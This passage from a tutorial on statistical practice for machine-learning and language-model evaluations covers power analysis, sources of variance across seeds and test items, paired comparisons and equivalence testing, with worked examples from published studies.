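The tutorial's 0.19 for ten runs is a forecast for a new experiment, not a restatement of a p-value, but it is based on a difference estimated from five noisy runs. If the true difference were half that size, 691 points, a two-sided test with ten runs of each variant would detect it about 22 percent of the time, instead of 69 percent.

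### High power does not turn into an upper limit

A non-significant result does not show that the true difference is smaller than the one the experiment had high power to detect, though researchers sometimes report that detectable difference as the largest that could still exist. In the Half-Cheetah comparison, a two-sided test with five runs of each variant has 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 2,400 points and 93 percent power to detect 3,000. The test found nothing significant, but this does not establish that the true difference is below 3,000.

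But the observed gap was 1,382 points, and the confidence interval reaches 3,128, so a true difference of 3,000 is still compatible with the scores. The power calculation doesn't reflect this because it doesn't use the observed gap.

*ZAPS-DA* comes close to this mistake. It properly uses the formula to calculate that its 150 pairs of episodes could detect a difference of about 24 reward points with 80 percent power. It then describes the smaller loss it observed as near-negligible, even though the 95 percent interval extends to a loss of almost 35 points.

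Hoenig and Heisey conclude that researchers should use confidence intervals after the data are collected. Readers can calculate these if they have the averages, the standard deviations and the number of runs. But many papers report only the design and the words "not significant". For those papers, the experiment's power to detect a difference that matters is the best available measure of how informative the result is.

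### Choosing the difference to look for

A power calculation needs a difference chosen independently of the result it is meant to interpret. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend the smallest difference that would change a decision. For example, if a new training method doubles the cost, a lab could decide that it is only worth using if it raises the score by at least 2 points, and use 2 points in the calculation. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka instead used the gaps between agents in their own data, they got 39 to 113 runs per agent, but they warn that choosing the gaps after seeing the data makes the required number of runs look too small.

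Suppose someone comparing the Half-Cheetah variants had decided before the experiment how large an advantage for parameter noise would matter. The table uses the spreads measured in the five-run comparison and a two-sided test at 0.05.

| Difference that matters | Share of action noise's average reward | Runs of each variant for 80% power, by the formula | Chance of detection with 5 runs | With 10 runs | With 20 runs |
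|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14% | 88 | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 22 | 18% | 42% | 74% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 6 | 63% | 94% | over 99% |

Someone who cares about an advantage of 500 points learns almost nothing from the non-significant result with five runs, because the test would have detected it only 8 percent of the time, hardly more than the 5 percent rate of false alarms. Someone who cares only about 2,000 points learns a little more, but the test would still have missed it more than a third of the time. Five runs are too few for any of these purposes. (Showing that the variants perform equally well is a different aim and needs its own calculation.)

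When the scores are not bell-shaped, or the test is not a t-test, researchers can simulate the experiment instead of using the formula. They generate artificial scores with a chosen difference built in, run the planned test on them, repeat this thousands of times and count how often the result is significant.

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) ran such a simulation after comparing a new training method with four baselines. In one noisy environment, a rank-based test on five seeds could not reject the null hypothesis. For the simulation, the researchers divided each method's scores by their average to remove the observed gaps between methods. They then multiplied the baselines' scores by 1.5, making the baselines' worst-case results 1.5 times those of the new method. The test detected this difference 33 percent of the time with five seeds, 69 percent with ten and 84 percent with fifteen.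 When they ran the actual comparison with fifteen seeds, the new method differed significantly from every baseline, with p-values below 0.002, so the five-seed test had missed a real difference.

The simulation drew its scores from the original five seeds, and the formula also needs an estimate of their spread. A small pilot experiment often gives an estimate that is too low. The number of runs needed is proportional to the variance, so a standard deviation that is 40 percent too low cuts the planned runs to about a third of the number needed.

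Colas and colleagues give an example in which two methods each have a true standard deviation of 1 and researchers want to detect a difference of 0.9. With a one-sided test, 80 percent power requires 17 runs of each method. Researchers who estimate the standard deviation as 0.6 would plan only 7 runs of each, and their actual power would be only about 46 percent by calculation. Colas and colleagues therefore advise at least 20 pilot runs of each method, and more runs in the main experiment than the power calculation gives.

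## Which sources of randomness does the result cover?

Adding runs reduces uncertainty only from sources of randomness that vary between runs. Researchers choose which sources to vary, such as the training seed, a language model's sampled answers or the test questions. That choice determines which claim the test can support, and it can change whether the difference is significant even when the scores stay the same.

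In the invented comparison, A led B by 3 points on average over three runs of each. Suppose A and B are training methods, each run trained a new model, and all six models answered the same 1,000 questions once. Suppose also that the 3-point gap has a standard error of 0.8 points if only the sampled answers vary, and 1.0 point if the questions vary too.

| What changes in a repeat | Claim about A's lead | Standard error | p-value |
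|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | These six models, with these answers | 0 | No test needed |
| Sampled answers | These six models on these 1,000 questions | 0.8 | 0.0002 |
| Answers and questions | These six models on all questions of this kind | 1.0 | 0.003 |
| Answers and training seeds | The two methods on these 1,000 questions | 2.4 | 0.29 |
| Answers, seeds and questions | The two methods on all questions of this kind | 2.5 | 0.29 |
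| The benchmark as well | The two methods on the wider task | Unknown from one benchmark | Unknown |

Two papers could correctly report different p-values from these scores, one 0.003 and the other 0.29. The p-value of 0.003 supports the claim that the three models trained with A are better, on average, than the three trained with B. It does not show that A is the better method, because a fourth model trained with A might score lower than any trained with B.

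Every run in the Half-Cheetah comparison used a new seed, so the p-value of 0.10 applies to the two DDPG variants and not just to the ten trained programs.

### Variance between runs and variance from the test items

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, split a score into three parts:

score = μ + a + e

Here μ is the method's long-run average score, a is how much better or worse than that average this trained model is, and e is the error due to which questions happened to be on the test. Suppose a method averages 75 percent. If one of its models would get 77 percent of all possible questions right but scores 76 percent on the test, then a is +2 points and e is −1 point.

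For any given model, e averages zero over all the test sets that researchers might have drawn. The luck of the questions is therefore uncorrelated with the quality of the model, and the two variances add up:

variance of a score = σ² + v

σ² is the variance between runs in how good the trained models really are, and v is the variance from the test items. If each method has n runs, and each run has its own random test set, the variance of the observed gap is

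(σ_A² + v_A) / n + (σ_B² + v_B) / n

More runs shrink every term in this formula, but a larger test set shrinks only v, which is p(1 − p)/m for a model with accuracy p on m questions. Suppose p is 75 percent and the models differ in accuracy from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 1,000 questions, the questions contribute a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and a score has a total standard deviation of 2.4 points. With 10,000 questions, the total falls to 2.05 points, and no number of questions can bring it below 2.

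### What a shared test set hides

Researchers usually test every run on the same questions. If those questions happen to be hard, all the scores fall together and the gap is unaffected. But if the test set happens to contain more geometry than usual and method A is good at geometry, A has an advantage that it would not have on another test set. Because this advantage is the same in every run, the spread between runs does not reveal it. Averaging more runs measures the gap on this test set more precisely but does not remove the advantage.

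Knopov and Shvai compared the two kinds of variance in public collections of models that differ only in their seeds. One holds 1,000 small image classifiers. The others are sets of 25 BERT language models, each pretrained separately and then adapted to one of three language tasks. The last column below shows how much one model's score would vary over new test sets of the same size, calculated from the accuracy and the size of the test set.

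| Task | Test items | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Standard deviation from new test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 10,000 | 48.7% | 1.4 points | 0.5 points |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 277 | 62.8% | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative review?) | 872 | 92.0% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| MNLI (a larger task similar to RTE) | 9,815 | 84.3% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

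On CIFAR-10 and RTE, most of the uncertainty comes from training, so a larger test set would help little. On SST-2 and MNLI, the scores vary less from run to run than new questions would make them vary. This can happen because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same items. All 25 models classified 82 percent of the SST-2 sentences correctly. The small spread shows that the score on these 872 sentences is stable, but a score on 872 other sentences could differ by more. (In a comparison of two methods, part of that difference would cancel out.)

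### Intervals that resample only the test items

A common way to get a confidence interval is to bootstrap the test items while keeping the trained models fixed. Knopov and Shvai checked how well this works for comparing training methods. They simulated two equally good methods tested on the same 4,000 items and counted how often a 95 percent interval contained the true difference of zero. The score was the probability that a model ranks an unfamiliar item above a familiar one.

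When the standard deviation between runs was 0.01, the intervals contained the true difference only about 53 percent of the time, for every number of runs tested from 2 to 12. A researcher who used these intervals as a test at the 0.05 level would get a false positive in almost half of comparisons between equal methods.

Extra runs do not improve coverage. They bring the observed gap closer to zero, but averaging over runs also smooths out the item-level noise that the interval measures, so the interval narrows just as fast. A coverage of 53 percent implies that the interval is only a little more than a third as wide as it should be.

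Resampling the runs as well as the items mostly fixes the problem. In the same setting, the resulting intervals contained the true difference about 84 percent of the time with two runs of each method, and 94 to 95 percent of the time with five to eight. For three or fewer runs, Knopov and Shvai recommend the interval from Welch's test.

The item-only interval is still valid for comparing two finished models, such as blood-cell classifiers a hospital might choose between, but not for supporting claims about the methods that produced them.

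### Which parts of training to vary

Researchers who do retrain their models often change only the initialisation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied each source of randomness 200 times while holding the others fixed, on five tasks covering images, language and the binding of protein fragments. The choice of training and test data produced the most variance. Changing the initialisation generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples or repeating the search for good hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training).

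Fixing a source of chance makes the scores look steadier but can make their average less accurate. Runs that share the same data split or hyperparameters share the same good or bad luck, so their scores are correlated. If V is the variance of one such run and ρ is the correlation between runs, the variance of the average of k runs is

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

As k grows, this variance approaches ρV, not zero. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of runs is no more precise than averaging two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found about the same limit when they changed only the initialisation. Even on the task where this worked best, many runs gave only the precision of two runs in which everything varied. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search, 100 runs gave the precision of between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task. These 100 runs took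 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the search each time.

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) separates the error from the test items into a part shared by all models trained on a fixed data split and a part specific to each trained model. Averaging K training runs on that split divides the specific part by K but leaves the shared part unchanged. Repeating a deterministic algorithm on the same split reduces neither part.

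Only new splits reduce the shared part. In cross-validation, researchers repeatedly set aside a different random portion of the data for testing, train on the rest and average the scores. Eve and colleagues measure the benefit as a *sample gain*, which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise score. In their simulations, 200 splits gave a gain of about 5 for a simple linear method and 15 for a method that draws random features. On medical images and customer reviews, 20 splits gave gains of up to about 11. Models trained on different splits often fail on different items, so testing an item again gives some new information. An older approximation ignores this by assuming that a model's error on a test item doesn't depend on its training examples, which implies that the gain cannot exceed 5 when a fifth of the data is set aside.

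Cross-validation can also change which method appears better. Eve and colleagues adapted two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from reviews. BERT had a slightly higher average score, but XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in roughly 70 to 85 percent of single splits because it usually did a little better and occasionally failed badly. A single split usually misses those failures. BERT ranked first 56 percent of the time with 20 splits, against 24 percent with one. A t-test compares only the average scores, not how often each method wins.

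Scores from overlapping splits are not independent, so a researcher cannot treat 20 splits as 20 independent runs in a t-test. Eve and colleagues found that average scores ranked the methods correctly much more often than significance tests within one round of cross-validation detected the real differences between them.

### Prediction noise and data noise in language models

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation in a language model's answers to the same question *prediction noise* and distinguishes it from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Together they make up the total noise:

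total variance = variance of the model's average score from question to question + average variance of its answers to the same question

For example, one model might have a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly, while another might always answer the same half of the questions correctly. Both average 50 percent and have the same total variance. All of the first model's variance is prediction noise, so its score can change whenever someone repeats the test. The second model gets the same score every time on the same questions, but its score could change on a new set.

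Repeated runs on fixed questions therefore measure only prediction noise. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, so their results support conclusions only about those tasks. Running each agent 36 times, which they calculated is needed to detect a one-point improvement, would have the same limit. Wang objects to Terminal-Bench's published error bars because they capture only prediction noise. That is enough for someone who cares only about the specific questions in a benchmark, but most people use a benchmark to judge a broader ability.

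To measure the two kinds of noise, Wang compared every pair of models on each benchmark, more than 100,000 pairs in all. For each pair, he took the difference between the two models' scores on every question and calculated how much these differences varied. Where he had several answers to each question, he could also separate prediction noise from data noise.

For two models with similar accuracy p that each answer N questions once, the total standard error of the gap was usually close to √(p(1 − p)/N), which a reader can calculate from a leaderboard. For two agents that each solve about 60 percent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a gap needs to be about 4.3 points to be significant at the 0.05 level.

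Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. Their relative size depends on the temperature. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, though the total barely changed. When prediction noise is larger, researchers can gain a lot of power by averaging several answers to each question. In one comparison of two models during training, the gap was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one answer per question (a p-value of about 0.09). After averaging over five successive saved versions of each model, the gap was 3.5 standard errors from zero (a p-value of about 0.0005).

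This noise does not include variation from the training seed. When Wang compared models that differed only in their seeds, significant differences occurred more often than they would by chance between equal models on some benchmarks, and less often on others. Such a difference can be real, because one seed may have produced a better model, but it can't be credited to the training method, which was the same for both.

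### Comparing models question by question

Wang's standard errors are small partly because he compared the models on each question, which is called a *paired* comparison. An *unpaired* comparison uses only the two overall scores, as if each model had answered different questions. If A scores 60 percent on this year's exam and B scored 50 percent on last year's, A may have scored higher only because this year's exam was easier. A difference in exam difficulty can't explain the gap if both took the same exam.

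Suppose that A gets 300 of 400 questions right and B gets 280, or 75 and 70 percent. The unpaired standard error is √((0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30)/400), or 3.2 points. The 5-point gap is 1.59 standard errors from zero, which is not significant. The paired test ignores the questions on which the models agree. It compares the number that only A got right, W_A, with the number that only B got right, W_B:

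z = (W_A − W_B) / √(W_A + W_B)

The table shows two ways in which the same accuracies could come about.

| | Unrelated models | Similar models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 210 | 260 |
| Only A right | 90 | 40 |
| Only B right | 70 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 80 |
| Accuracy of A and B | 75% and 70% | 75% and 70% |
| Unpaired p-value | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Paired z | 20/√160 = 1.58 | 20/√60 = 2.58 |
| Paired p-value | 0.11 | 0.01 |

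Pairing the results by question makes no difference if the models' successes are unrelated. But if the models mostly succeed on the same questions, they disagree on few, and a lead of 40 to 20 among those disagreements is unlikely to be luck. An unpaired test on shared questions may therefore give a non-significant result only because it ignores which questions each model answered correctly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends comparing systems item by item for the same reason.

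The gain can be large. For HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models with accuracies near 50 percent must differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired test, 8 points in a paired test, and 2 to 4 points in a paired test that also averages several answers. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that, across 40 comparisons among five open models, a standard unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula.

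Even with pairing, many leaderboard positions are uncertain. Kotawala calls a gap resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a true difference of that size 80 percent of the time. Eleven of the 40 comparisons failed this standard, as did four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions. The calculation uses the observed gap, so it restates the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. A gap is resolved only if it is at least 2.8 standard errors from zero, or a p-value of about 0.005, so an unresolved gap can still be significant at the 0.05 level.

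Those counts treat the questions as independent draws, but MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, and one model may be ahead mainly in a few of them. When Kotawala allowed for this, six of the nine gaps were unresolved. The fourth-place model led the fifth by 6.6 points, and the number of questions needed to detect that lead rose from 432 to 13,621. The correction is rough with only 14 subjects, but whether a gap is resolved clearly depends on whether researchers treat only the questions as a sample or the subjects too.

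Pairing runs by seed is less dependable than pairing by question, because both models get the same question but the same seed need not affect two different methods in the same way. In two of the image-classifier comparisons by Knopov and Shvai, the scores of runs with the same seed were, if anything, negatively correlated. If such a correlation is real, pairing widens the interval.

### The choice of benchmark

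Knopov and Shvai point out that neither more runs nor resampled questions account for the choice of benchmark. In one comparison, they tested two learning rates for adapting BERT on 25 pretrained copies of the model, and the lower rate was better on all three language tasks.

| Benchmark | Advantage of the lower learning rate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.4 points | 0.3 to 0.5 |
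| SST-2 | 0.8 points | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| RTE | 9.8 points | 7.4 to 12.3 |

The intervals do not overlap. Each covers the randomness of the pretraining seed on its own benchmark, but not the variation between benchmarks. A researcher who had used only MNLI would have reported a tiny improvement with high precision, and one who had used only RTE would have reported a huge improvement. Training more models would have made each researcher more certain of their own estimate.

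The test conditions are a similar choice, as Anthropic's experiment with computing resources showed. Repeating a test under one set of conditions does not show what would happen under another.

The same limit applies to the Half-Cheetah comparison. All the runs used that one simulated robot, so the significant result with ten runs of each variant supports the claim that parameter noise is better on Half-Cheetah, but does not show that it would also be better on other simulated robots.

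## What would show that two models perform equally well?

Researchers can at most show that any true difference between two models is too small to matter. No finite experiment can show that the difference is exactly zero, a point that *Making 'null effects' informative*, a guide to interpreting null results, makes about comparisons of any two groups. A high p-value doesn't show that the difference is too small to matter, because small or noisy experiments often produce high p-values whether or not the models differ.

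Two models can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so overlap doesn't show that they perform equally well. Suppose two models score 80 and 83 percent in independent tests, each with a standard error of 1 point. Their 95 percent intervals, 78 to 82 and 81 to 85, overlap. But the standard error of the difference is 1.41 points, so the 3-point difference is 2.12 standard errors from zero and the p-value is 0.03.

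Two 95 percent confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is significant. Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors from its average, so two intervals of equal width overlap until the gap between the averages exceeds 3.92 standard errors. A significant difference requires a gap of only 1.96 × √2, or about 2.77, standard errors, because two independent averages rarely both have large errors that shift the gap in the same direction. When the two intervals just touch, the p-value is already about 0.006.

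### When "within noise" becomes a rule

A high p-value can also influence how a benchmark is designed. In Anthropic's experiment with computing resources, engineers ran one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different limits. At the strictest limit (1x), the server stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the resources the benchmark specifies for it, and 5.8 percent of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. At three times those resources (3x), the infrastructure error rate fell to 2.1 percent, and the score rose by roughly 2 points (p = 0.40). The engineers recommend giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two levels "fall within noise of each other". They suggest 3x as a reasonable ceiling for this benchmark.

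If the p-value comes from a two-sided test of a 2-point gain, the standard error is about 2.4 points and the 90 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from about −2 to 6 points. The upper end is as large as the 6-point gain the engineers measured when they removed the limit altogether.

The rule is also easier to meet with less data. With a quarter as many runs, the standard error would double, and even a 6-point gain would have a p-value of about 0.21. A maintainer who tested that little could conclude that having no ceiling is "within noise", while one who tested far more might have to reject a ceiling that adds half a point.

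The engineers have better evidence than the p-value that scores at 1x and 3x are similar. They found that most of the tasks that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading toward a correct solution. Infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 points between 1x and 3x, so if most of the tasks that no longer crashed still failed, preventing crashes added less than 1.9 points to the score. This argument assumes that extra resources help only by preventing crashes. That stops being true above 3x, where the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6.

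### The equivalence test, step by step

An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim that two methods are alike. It comes from drug research, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that it delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the body as the original. The standard version is TOST ("two one-sided tests").

Researchers begin by fixing an *equivalence margin*, δ, the largest true difference that would not matter in practice. They then reverse the usual null hypothesis. Instead of assuming that the true difference is zero, they assume that it is at least δ in one direction or the other:

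null hypothesis: true difference ≤ −δ or true difference ≥ δ

They test each half of this hypothesis separately:

t_lower = (observed gap + δ) / standard error

t_upper = (observed gap − δ) / standard error

A large positive t_lower is evidence against a difference of −δ or below, and a large negative t_upper is evidence against a difference of δ or above. Researchers declare the methods equivalent only if both one-sided tests are significant, so they report the larger of the two p-values.

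The coding agent Devstral-2, for example, scored 0.3 points higher at a temperature of zero than at its recommended temperature, over ten runs at each setting. The standard error of the difference was 0.61 points. If someone had decided in advance that a difference of 2 points either way would not matter, t_lower would be 2.3 / 0.61, or about 3.8, with a p-value of 0.001, and t_upper would be −1.7 / 0.61, or about −2.8, with a p-value of 0.007. Both p-values are below 0.05, so the two settings are equivalent within 2 points. With a margin of 1 point, the larger p-value is 0.14 and the test does not show equivalence.

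A confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, state that at a significance level of 0.05, two methods are equivalent if the whole 90 percent interval lies inside the margin. For Devstral-2 that interval is −0.8 to 1.4. The level is 90 percent because each one-sided test leaves out 5 percent on its own side. Using two tests does not raise the false-alarm rate above 5 percent. The true difference cannot be both above δ and below −δ, so researchers could wrongly declare equivalence only by rejecting the half of the null hypothesis that is true.

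In an equivalence test, a false positive means declaring two methods equivalent when they differ by at least the margin. A small or noisy experiment usually fails this test because its confidence interval is wide, but it would easily produce a non-significant result in an ordinary significance test.

Sometimes only one direction matters. A team replacing a model with a copy that costs less to run needs to know that the copy is not much worse, but not whether it is better. The team can run just the test against a loss of δ, called a *non-inferiority* test, which needs fewer runs than testing in both directions.

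### Four possible outcomes

Researchers can run an ordinary test and an equivalence test on the same scores. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) lists the four combinations of results. The table gives an example of each, two of them from Knopov and Shvai's comparisons of learning rates for BERT models.

| Comparison | Margin | 90 percent interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
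| Devstral-2 at two temperatures | 2 points | −0.8 to 1.4 | No | Yes |
| Learning rates on MNLI | 1 point | 0.3 to 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Learning rates on RTE | 1 point | 7.4 to 12.3 | Yes | No |
| Half-Cheetah, five runs of each variant | 500 points | −20 to 2,785 | No | No |

On MNLI, one learning rate is better, but by too little to matter. On RTE, the difference is real and far larger than the margin. On SST-2, the difference is significant, but the data don't settle whether it is large enough to matter, because the interval of 0.67 to 1.01 points extends just past the 1-point margin. With a margin of 2 points, the two rates would be equivalent on SST-2.

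The Half-Cheetah comparison is inconclusive. The scores are consistent with a true difference of zero and with one far above 500 points. They would show that parameter noise and action noise are equivalent only if the equivalence margin were above 2,785 points, which is 79 percent of action noise's average reward. Even if the observed gap had been exactly zero, with the same spreads, the 90 percent interval would have extended about 1,400 points in each direction, too far to show equivalence within 500 points.

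The later experiment with ten runs of each variant gives a 90 percent interval of about 630 to 2,630 points. Those runs show that parameter noise is better by more than the 500-point margin, because the whole interval lies above it.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) used both an equivalence test and overlapping intervals. The researchers asked 47 people to rate how closely ten models' answers to 62 questions matched expert reference answers, and scored each model by its average deviation from those references. Eight models scored between 77.6 and 80.5 percent. An ordinary test found no significant difference among these eight. Equivalence tests on all 28 pairs then found every pair equivalent within 5 points, and 24 equivalent within 3.

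The paper puts its two best models, Claude at 47.0 percent and Gemini at 49.4, in one tier because their confidence intervals overlap and the gap is small next to the spread between questions. From the paper's standard deviations and the correlation between the two models' scores, the 90 percent interval for the gap is about −4 to 9 points. That is too wide to show equivalence within 5 points, the margin that the other eight models met. Despite their similar averages, the two models also differ widely by subject. Gemini deviated less than Claude on reasoning questions (26.3 percent against 40.1) but far more on specialist knowledge (82.7 against 45.9).

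### How many runs it takes

Knopov and Shvai started from a case in which the equivalence test had almost no chance of succeeding. An earlier study by Knopov had compared two ways of training an image model that can also recognise unfamiliar kinds of image, with two runs of each. The average AUROC, the probability that the model ranks an unfamiliar image above a familiar one, was 0.7022 for one method and 0.7079 for the other, a gap of 0.0056 before rounding. With a margin of 0.01, the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.33. The 90 percent interval for the gap ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the equivalence range of −0.01 to 0.01.

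To find out whether this was bad luck, they simulated the experiment with the same spread between runs. Two runs of each method showed equivalence only about 3 percent of the time, even when the methods were identical. At that spread, an interval from two runs typically extends about 0.023 on either side of the estimate, so it can fit inside a margin of 0.01 only if the runs agree unusually well.

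Their planning formula resembles the one for detecting a difference:

n = 2s² (z_α + z_power)² / δ²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, and z_α is 1.64 because each test is one-sided. For 80 percent power, z_power is 1.28, not the 0.84 used for detecting a difference. If the methods are equal, the interval can extend past the margin on either side, so the 20 percent chance of failure splits into 10 percent per side. With s = 0.0080 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 11 runs per method, or 12 after allowing for the uncertainty in s.

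Twelve runs per method are enough only if the methods perform identically. If the true difference equals the observed 0.0056, it takes up more than half of the equivalence margin, and 12 runs would show equivalence 36 percent of the time. Reaching 80 percent would take about 42 runs. These counts depend on a spread estimated from four runs, and that estimate is so uncertain that the number needed could be anywhere from 4 per method to thousands.

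By the same formula, if the Half-Cheetah variants were truly equal, it would take about 96 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within 500 points. Detecting a true difference of 500 points would take 88 runs of each, so positive evidence of equality requires only slightly more runs than a well-planned test for a difference.

Knopov and Shvai checked the formula on the 1,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers that differ only in their seeds. For each group size, they drew two groups at random and ran the equivalence test on them, repeating this 5,000 times. The true difference was zero, so the test should have shown equivalence. At a margin of 1.73 accuracy points, the formula gives 12 runs per group, and with groups of that size the test showed equivalence 79 percent of the time. At a margin of 1 point, the formula gives 33 runs per group, and the test showed equivalence 80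 percent of the time.

Exactly the equivalence margin was also added to every score in one group, so any finding of equivalence would be a false alarm. The highest false-alarm rate in any of these tests was 5.5 percent, close to the intended 5 percent.

Planning from a small pilot worked less well. When the spread was estimated from five runs per method and the formula was used to set the number of runs, the test passed only 60 to 66 percent of the time instead of 80. Two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs. Using a cautious upper estimate of the spread raised the success rate to about 80 percent but required about one and a half times as many runs in total.

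The test can also go wrong when a method occasionally fails outright. If a new method fails in one run out of 20 and each failure lowers its score by 40 points, the failures lower its long-run average by 2 points. But five runs will include no failure 77 percent of the time, and the method may then pass the test for equivalence with one that never fails. Knopov and Shvai recommend looking for such failures in the individual runs before testing the average, and warn that a short pilot without failures cannot rule them out.

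When researchers compare two finished models, they need enough test questions rather than enough runs. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions are needed to show that a compressed model is equivalent to its original. The paired version of the formula replaces 2s² with the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compressed models and their originals typically disagree in this way on 14 percent of questions. At that rate, Singh finds that 2,164 questions are enough to show equivalence within a margin of 2 points, compared with 7,727 if researchers ignore the pairing.

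Those counts use 0.84 for z_power, which is correct for showing that the compressed model is not more than 2 points worse. Showing equivalence in both directions with the same power would take about 3,000 MMLU questions. With 2,164, the equivalence test would succeed only about 60 percent of the time, even if the models were equally accurate.

### Choosing the margin

The verdict depends on the margin, and researchers can abuse their freedom to choose it. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matches its original and found none that stated a margin in advance. Without one, researchers can decide what counts as "negligible degradation" after they have seen the scores.

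The best margins are based on a decision or a consequence. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, doctors who measure back pain on a 100-millimetre scale treat 9 millimetres as the smallest difference that matters, because that is where patients start to say they feel slightly better rather than the same. Knopov and Shvai justify their margin of 0.01 by noting that one of the two training methods is more complicated, and they judged a smaller gain not worth the trouble. They acknowledge that the earlier study adopted this margin during the analysis, not before the experiment.

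The margin may also have to depend on how accurate the models are. Williams points out that a 1-point gain removes a fifth of the errors of a classifier that is 95 percent accurate, but would matter much less for one that is 75 percent accurate.

A margin can also come from a theory's prediction. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares two explanations for why language models lose track during long chains of exact steps. One is that the models merely prefer the wrong length of reasoning. If so, Guo and colleagues expect that training them on examples of the ideal length would raise accuracy by at least 5 points, but they measured a gain of 0.9. An equivalence test with a margin of 5 points or less could reject that explanation, as long as readers accept the 5-point prediction, which supporters of the explanation have not made themselves.

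Margins based on the spread of scores are harder to defend. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, trained a small language model to adjust loudspeaker settings in response to requests such as "make it warmer". Eleven listeners rated its settings and those of a larger model, GPT-4o mini, on 30 requests, using a scale from 1 to 5. The small model averaged 3.04 and the larger one 2.92, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.095). The researchers then ran an equivalence test with a margin of 0.25, and the 90 percent interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.229, lay inside it.

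The interval lies within the equivalence margin but excludes zero, so a one-sided test at the 0.05 level would have found the small model significantly better. Two models can be equivalent within a margin even if one is slightly better, as in the MNLI example, but calling the result "parity" omits that advantage. With a margin of 0.2, the test would not have shown equivalence.

The researchers defend 0.25 as stricter than the common rule of thumb of half the standard deviation of the ratings, which would be 0.44. But that rule is based on how much ratings vary, not on how large a difference matters to listeners. A difference of 0.25 would result if one rating in four rose by a full point, and some listeners might consider that worth having. The researchers' statistical model also assumes that listeners differ in how harshly they rate but not in which system they prefer, so the interval may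 be too narrow for a claim about listeners outside the study.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) similarly sets a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, because 3 points is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human annotators. The second reason is more relevant, since few readers would worry about a difference that careful raters can't agree on. But individual disagreements largely average out over many texts, so a 3-point difference in the averages could still be real and noticeable.

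Researchers can show how much the choice of margin affects the result by testing several. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ways of routing text through language models that are divided into specialised parts. Of ten pairs of designs, five were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten were equivalent at 0.03 and 0.05. The paper also includes a router that is supposed to differ, to check that the test can tell designs apart. The interval for its difference in loss is −0.041 to −0.025, so it fails the equivalence test at a margin of 0.03 but would pass at 0.05.

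When no practical or theoretical margin is available, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the experiment has the resources to detect. This gives researchers a starting point, but it has the same weakness as the "within noise" rule, since a smaller experiment gets a wider margin. With five runs of each Half-Cheetah variant and 80 percent power, the margin would be about 2,200 points, so an improvement of more than 60 percent would count as negligible. Knopov and Shvai reject this fallback for a similar reason and want the margin to come from the practical decision.

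Other researchers avoid choosing a margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin at which its data would pass an equivalence test. This margin is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90 percent interval, which would be 2,785 points for the five-run Half-Cheetah comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does the same but warns that such a margin only excludes larger differences and does not establish equivalence. The paper advises reading one of its comparisons, where the tightest margin was 0.427 standard deviations, as inconclusive.

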